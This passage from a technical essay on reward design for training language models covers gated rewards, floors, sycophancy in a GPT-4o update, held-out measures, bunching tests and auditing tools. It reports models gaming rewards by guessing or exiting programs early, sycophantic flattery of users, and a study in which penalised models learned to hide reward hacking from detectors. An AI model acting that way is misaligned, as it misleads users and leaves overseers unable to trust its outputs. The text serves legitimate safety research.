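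Li, Woo and colleagues attribute the failure of the weighted sum to normalisation. On a hard problem, all eight answers in a group may be wrong. If only one of them is short, it gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. After GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the short wrong answer has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if brevity had a weight of 1. The weight therefore has no effect on the problems where the model most needs to keep working. Normalisation doesn't explain why the minimum failed, since the minimum gives no reward for a short wrong answer. It more likely failed because long correct solutions got no reward either, so training reinforced the occasional lucky guess.

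The brevity reward was a threshold, so a response of 199 tokens earned as much as one of nine. The guessing models could have included about 190 more tokens of working without losing any reward. Under a threshold, the best policy may not need to sacrifice more than passing requires, but training can still reinforce the most extreme way of passing if the model finds it first.

Reducing the weight of the added reward sometimes worked. Another test added a reward for giving a negative number as the final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B still solved 61.6% of the problems within four attempts. With the same weights, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved 4.0% and gave negative answers almost every time, so a designer could not have safely reused the larger model's weights on it.

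The gate also worked in programming. Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded programs for finishing within three milliseconds, which no correct program in their collection could do. When Qwen3-4B was trained on an equal sum of the correctness and speed rewards, 91% of its programs exited immediately, and it solved 10.8% of the problems within four attempts. With the gate, it solved 58.5%, close to the 59.3% it reached when trained on correctness alone.

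These added rewards were artificial, and a 200-token cutoff is severe for hard mathematics. The length penalty in *DAPO* starts at 16,384 tokens and would give a model much less reason to guess. The results are better evidence that summing rewards can fail badly than of how often it does so in practice.

### What a gate leaves out

A gate leaves the added behaviour unrewarded whenever a response fails the main test. In *QuarkMedSearch*, a wrong answer receives 0 whether or not its format is correct. If a designer gates readability on correctness, the model gets no reward for writing readable code on problems it cannot solve, even though readability may matter most when a person has to repair a failed program. For a behaviour that matters even when the task fails, such as not deleting a user's files, the designer could reverse the gate and reward task success only if the model behaved acceptably.

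The designer has to decide which reward should control the gate. Li, Woo and colleagues propose a test for choosing it. They train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the model least from its starting policy, reasoning that exploiting a reward usually requires unusual behaviour. In their experiments, that reward was always correctness. They acknowledge that a reward can move the model very little and still fail to match what people want.

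Unlike a gate, a floor requires only a minimum of one behaviour while the other is maximised. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies floors while a model is writing, without training it. Its method, SITAlign, considers ten possible next tokens at each step and estimates how the finished response would score on each reward. It then favours tokens that raise the main score, and gives the other scores only as much weight as is needed to meet their floors.

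To choose a floor for harmlessness, the researchers generated 20 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses with scores of −12 or higher to be harmless. They therefore treated improvement above −12 as mostly unnecessary and tried to make responses as helpful as possible.

GPT-4 then compared the responses with those of the baseline model. The share of comparisons that SITAlign won or tied on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than for a method that used a weighted combination. SITAlign still met its floor for harmlessness, though the other method did better on that measure. When the researchers raised the floor, helpfulness fell, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

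How well a floor works depends on the designer's judgement in setting it. If 90% of responses above the floor are harmless, up to 10% are not, which a designer may find unacceptable. The floor in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* also applies to the expected score, so many harmless responses could offset a few very harmful ones, as in the coin-toss example.

Some objectives have an upper limit as well as a lower one. An animal needs enough food and water, but too much of either is harmful. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues have built benchmarks around such bounded objectives. In tests published in 2025, they described the objectives to language models and asked them to keep several quantities in balance over many steps. The models often did this correctly at first, then drifted into raising one quantity without limit and ignoring the others. The tests show that a model can state a bounded objective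 correctly and still fail to act on it. They don't measure how well a bounded reward works in training, because the researchers did not train the models on these objectives.

### Adding a reward to a working system

A new reward can also weaken an old one that was protecting something else unnoticed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

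OpenAI explained in May that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy.

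OpenAI presents this as an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that separates the new reward from the other changes. But the explanation is consistent with how weighted sums work. When a designer adds a reward to several existing ones, each existing reward has a smaller share of the influence, even if its weight stays the same. A behaviour that only one of them protected may then decline.

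Adding rewards also protects only the behaviours the designer thought of. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, adding an attribute to the proxy protects that attribute, but every attribute still missing ends at its lowest value. The designer also needs a working measure of each behaviour, unlike the readability score that gave 0.99 to an untranslated sentence. The evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because its evaluation scores were good and the users who tried it responded favourably.

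## How neglected behaviour is detected

OpenAI's evaluations missed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update because none of them measured it. Harmon et al. (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, use the term *risk auditing* to mean searching for harmful changes that may be hidden by better results on the target task. They warn that a model can pass one kind of audit and fail another, so a designer usually needs several methods.

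### Held-out measures

A *held-out measure* is a score for a valued behaviour that is kept out of the reward. To track readability, for example, a designer sets aside some programming problems before training and has programmers judge whether they can follow the starting model's solutions. The designer repeats the test with the same problems at every saved checkpoint.

It is better to plot the results against the measured outcome than against training steps. In the earlier example with normal distributions, a plot against training steps could make the linear reward look more harmful than the threshold reward only because it had raised the outcome further.

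The curve of readability against pass rate can also help identify why readability changed. If readability holds steady and then drops at the highest pass rates, the model may have found a shortcut. If readability changes while the pass rate stays the same, drift is more likely. The designer needs a second training run under a different reward schedule to find out whether the schedule is responsible.

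A small test can easily miss a real decline. Suppose a share p of the starting model's programs is readable, and programmers judge n programs from each checkpoint. The smallest decline that a standard test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 60% of the programs are readable at first, this gives:

| Programs per checkpoint | Detectable decline, different problems | Detectable decline, same problems |
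|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5,000 | 3 points | 2 points |

The figures in the last column are for an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two checkpoints' results on the same problem, which removes some of the noise. Detecting a decline half as large takes four times as many programs.

Earlier, the number of Qwen2.5-7B responses that complied with instructions fell from 67 to 44 out of 420. If the samples were independent, a test with 420 responses in each would miss a true drop of this size about a third of the time. False alarms become likely when a designer checks many measures. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Correcting for this raises the smallest detectable decline with 200 programs from 14 percentage points to 19.

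Examining more programs from a single training run doesn't make up for the lack of other runs, because two runs with the same reward can produce models with different habits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists the number of independent runs among the facts a defensible report on reward hacking should state. It also recommends keeping neglect of unmeasured qualities separate from exploitation of tests, not combining them into one rate.

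When the reward comes from a reward model, a second reward model can serve as the held-out measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two models' scores as a measure of over-optimisation. A growing gap is evidence that something other than quality is raising the first model's score, but it does not show which behaviour is responsible. If both reward models learned the same bias, the gap may not grow.

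### Reviewing whole pieces of work

People can also judge a whole piece of work instead of scoring one quality at a time. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent did not see the developers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

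The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, and none was ready to use. The table gives the share with each kind of flaw:

| Flaw | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
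| Other quality problems, such as verbose code | 64% | 50% |

The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a task.

By the covariance formula, rewarding test success changes a flaw's frequency only if passing and failing programs differ in how often they have it. Apart from core functionality, METR saw no major differences between the two columns, which would suggest that rewarding test success neither removes these flaws nor directly encourages them. But with 11 submissions in one group and four in the other, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 70 percentage points or more.

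In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches.

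METR counted that 68% as full marks, so a model whose patches the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the approval score was on average 24.2 points lower than the automated test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

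Reviewers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Poor quality is the closest of these to neglect as defined here. A patch that passes the tests without solving the problem is a different kind of failure, because the tests were meant to check whether the problem was solved.

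Code quality sometimes rose as models improved. Claude 4.5 Sonnet differed from the earlier Claude 4 Opus mainly in its better code quality, while GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models. Training can therefore raise test scores and code quality together, though METR does not know what rewards the developers used.

The review was also stricter than ordinary practice in one way, because the models could not revise their patches after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

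The scoring also depends on the tests rejecting only bad patches. OpenAI warns that tests written for one change can reject other valid solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and a spot check of 27 issues found one exception.

Both studies compare models with what maintainers want, not with an earlier checkpoint or another reward schedule, so they can't show that a reward caused the flaws. A designer could repeat the review before and after training, but this would take many patches. With 60 patches from each checkpoint and an approval rate near 50%, the review would reliably detect only a drop of about 26 percentage points or more.

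### Signs of a threshold

If a threshold has shaped a model's behaviour, its outcomes may pile up just above the threshold. Economists look for this *bunching* in incomes near the point where a tax rate changes. The same test works for a model:

1. Score several thousand responses and count how many fall into each narrow range of the outcome.
2. Leave out the ranges near the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the other counts.
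3. Compare the counts near the threshold with the curve.

Suppose a program must pass 80% of its tests, and the curve predicts 100 programs between 80% and 82%. Chance variation has a standard deviation of about 10, so it would be very unlikely to produce a count of 150.

Scores can cluster just above the threshold even if training hasn't taught the model to stop there. A pass-or-fail reward makes all passing responses more likely by the same factor, so the number of responses jumps at the threshold. Most of them score close to it because very high scores were already rare in the starting model. In the earlier example, where the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, 58% of passing programs score within half a standard deviation of the threshold, the same share as before training.

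A better comparison is therefore with the passing responses of the starting model. If 58% of its passing programs fall in that range and 70% of the trained model's do, with 400 passing programs from each, the difference is about 3.6 standard errors. Something else, such as a length penalty, may then be lowering outcomes towards the threshold. This comparison takes many attempts when passes are rare. At a pass rate of 16%, the starting model needs about 2,500 attempts to produce 400 passes.

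Scores can also cluster at the 80% threshold, or leave a gap below it, for reasons unrelated to the reward. With only ten tests, every score is a multiple of 10%, so many programs will score exactly 80%. A common bug may make programs fail the same fifth of the tests. Logs that leave out failed attempts also create a gap below the threshold. The designer can check by training another model with the threshold at 70%. If the threshold causes the cluster, the cluster should move to 70%.

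The test for scores piled up at the threshold can also miss a real effect. An agent that can't predict its exact score aims somewhat above the threshold, which spreads the pile out. If the threshold is 100%, no scores can lie above it, so the designer needs extra tests that don't count toward the reward.

Bunching is harmless if nobody wants more than the threshold requires, so the designer should also use a finer or stricter measure to check whether quality levels off beyond it. In the box-drawing experiment, the network trained with a threshold at an overlap of 0.5 matched the network trained on a linear reward at that standard, and its lack of precision showed only at stricter ones. Quality may also level off because the model has reached the limit of its ability, and comparing it with a model trained on a linear reward helps to distinguish the two causes.

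For an agent that works on several tasks at once, the designer can plot the time spent on each task against its initial pass rate. A peak in the middle would resemble what Neal and Schanzenbach found for pupils near a pass mark. But the agent may also spend more time on borderline tasks because extra work is most useful there, which is another reason to compare its behaviour with that of an agent trained on a linear reward.

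Plots of *improvement* against initial pass rate can also show improvement where none occurred. A model that solves a problem 50% of the time has about a 4% chance of succeeding in at most four of 16 attempts. Out of 1,000 such problems, about 38 would look hard at first and then appear to improve greatly without any training. To avoid this, the designer should use one set of attempts to sort the problems and another to measure the starting pass rate.

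### Predicting neglect before training

The methods so far require a trained model. Wang and Huang propose predicting the changes in advance with their distortion index, which compares how strongly an agent pursues a quality with how much people value it. The designer lists the qualities that matter and asks experts or users how much each is worth. The designer then estimates how sensitive the reward is to each quality, using the reward model's gradients if it is a neural network. Otherwise, the designer can alter responses, for example by deleting the comments from a program, and score them again. The qualities with the lowest index are most at risk of neglect.

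In this ranking, every quality that the reward leaves out has the same index, 1 − λ, so the index can't predict which of them will be neglected most. Wang and Huang left empirical tests for future work.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, implements a version of the index based on how well a set of test cases covers each quality. Nadaf describes an experiment to validate this version but has not run it. The designer would build a reward model with one quality deliberately left out of its evaluation, compute the index, train a model on the reward with PPO, and check whether that quality declines.

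The library's first results suggest caution in inferring a reward model's sensitivities from its internal parts. Nadaf measured how much each part contributed directly to the score, then swapped its activity between a better and a worse response to see how much the score changed. The correlation between the parts' rankings on these two measures averaged −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for another. The test used only one pair of responses per quality, but it is a reason to prefer altering the response itself to examining the model's parts.

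Even an accurate sensitivity may poorly predict the size of the change. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a preference in two reward models, which then scored the favoured responses 0.48 and 0.53 higher. The corresponding differences in the trained policies were only about 0.08 and 0.12.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of this general kind, though not the index, in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who proposed the log-sigmoid reward.) They edited a reward model to change how much it favoured headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They fixed their forecasts before they continued training six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

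Their first forecast applies the covariance formula to the *change* in reward:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z]\approx\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,\,R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}})$$

Here z is a trait such as length, κ is a constant representing how far training moves the model, and the covariance is averaged over prompts. To estimate the covariance, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored them with both reward models. The second forecast used sensitivities, which they measured by deleting a feature from a response and scoring the response again.

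Both forecasts were correct about the direction of all 20 changes where the predicted direction was the same for all six starting models. But the covariance explained 82% of the size of the changes in the three main traits after 200 steps, compared with 50% for the sensitivities. These results cover six of the eight edited reward models. The researchers excluded the other two under a rule set in advance because they led to runaway length.

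Most of the difference between the forecasts came from length, where the covariance explained 84% of the change and the sensitivities explained 7%. None of the edits targeted length, but a reward model that favoured headers more strongly also gave higher scores to the longer responses that contained them. This matters for neglect because it shows that a trait can change a great deal without being on the designer's list of rewarded features.

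Measuring sensitivities one at a time can also miss interactions. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

The covariance forecast can fail later in training. Wang and colleagues also used it to predict how each of six edits would change the gap between the training reward and the scores of two stronger reward models. The predicted ranking of the edits closely matched the observed one after 20 to 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94), but the order had largely reversed after 160 to 200 steps (−0.77). The order held when they replaced the reward model with better ones instead of making edits. They recommend recalculating the covariance at later checkpoints.

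A designer could use the same calculation to compare a linear reward with a threshold reward by scoring samples from the starting model under both. That comparison has not been tested, and the evidence comes from one small model and traits that simple rules can detect.

Designers who have no list of traits can still use the specificity measure that Viswanathan and colleagues proposed as a warning. On the Wimbledon question, with a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 treated equally good answers as ties in only 25% of pairs. Low specificity suggests that training could reinforce something irrelevant, but does not identify it.

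### Searching for changes that nobody listed

Early measurements are little help when a behaviour later changes suddenly. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied agents trained on flawed rewards, varying network size, training time, the precision of actions and the noise in observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour shifted abruptly once agents reached a certain capability, and the true reward fell sharply.

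A threshold can produce such a shift by itself. In the coding example, readability dropped to zero as soon as the agent could put in enough effort to reach the threshold. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues more generally that optimising a flawed reward may make a policy jump to qualitatively different behaviour. A good result on a small model or an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about a larger model or a later checkpoint.

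Pan and his co-authors proposed treating the problem as *anomaly detection*, in which a program decides whether a policy is behaving abnormally, and offered several simple detectors. One method is to compare the policy's actions with those of a trusted policy in the same situations. This works without a list of behaviours to check, but it requires a trusted policy, and a harmless change of strategy can look as abnormal as a harmful one.

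Current audits of language models use a similar comparison, called *model diffing*. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a version that doesn't require access to a model's internals. The auditor gives two models the same prompts, and another program proposes hypotheses about how their responses differ. An ordinary language model proposed hypotheses well enough to be a strong baseline for more elaborate methods. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for differences inside the networks, and presents its method as a first step that needs validation by other means.

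*Hodoscope* (2026) applies the idea to agents. It summarises each action without the details of the task, turns the summaries into lists of numbers, and places them on a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together. It then highlights areas where one group of runs has many more actions than another and selects examples. People read the examples and decide whether the difference is a problem.

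An auditor can also look for neglect by using the map to find what the starting model did more often than the trained one. If an agent stopped checking its work before finishing, the part of the map showing those checks would become sparser. The map might not show a decline in readable variable names, because a summary of the action would probably omit the names. The method also can't reveal that a behaviour is missing if neither model ever had it.

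Researchers test auditing tools on models whose hidden behaviour is already known. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with a deliberately planted behaviour and judges whether a tool's output would help an auditor who doesn't know about that behaviour. Such exercises have had mixed results. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing games in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases of a reward model, and some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. A planted behaviour is something the model does, so success at finding it may not carry over to noticing something the model has stopped doing.

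### Two difficulties

People can't write a test for a behaviour they haven't thought of. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Few designers would have thought to measure apologies in advance, and the policy apologised more and more until training collapsed.

Open-ended review can catch faults that nobody has listed. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR could explain their objections in their own words, so they could reject a patch for such a fault. But a reviewer who reads one response at a time will not notice that the model now gives everyone the same answer, so reviewers should also see several responses to the same prompt, from before and after training. Developers also have to act on what reviewers report, unlike OpenAI, which released the GPT-4o update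 despite its testers' doubts.

A held-out measure stops being held out once it guides training, even if it never enters the reward. Suppose a designer saves 20 checkpoints, all of which write readable programs 60% of the time, and keeps the one with the best readability score. If each score comes from a separate sample of 200 programs, the best score will typically be about 66% by chance alone. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new programs corrects this error.

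New programs don't help if the measure is flawed. A designer who repeatedly picks the model that scores best on the translation experiment's automatic readability measure will favour whatever raises that score, including simple English. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) describes the same problem with benchmarks, where developers shift their effort towards what a single index measures and away from what people value.

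Designers can rotate their measures. For example, they might use three measures of readability to tune the training, hold others back until the final decision, and then retire any measure that has influenced a choice. They would apply both the old and new measures to a few checkpoints so that results stay comparable over time. The measures should also differ in kind, because five automatic scores from the same language model are likely to share its mistakes.

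Rotating measures within the reward does not keep them independent of training. If each response is rewarded on one of ten measures picked at random, its expected reward is the average of its scores on all ten. Training then raises that average, so none of the ten is held out.

Rewarding a model for passing an audit can make the audit unreliable and also teach the model to hide bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and others, which found that a model penalised for detected reward hacking can learn to hide it. Designers who want to keep using a detector may therefore do better to change the reward that caused the problem and leave the detector out of training.
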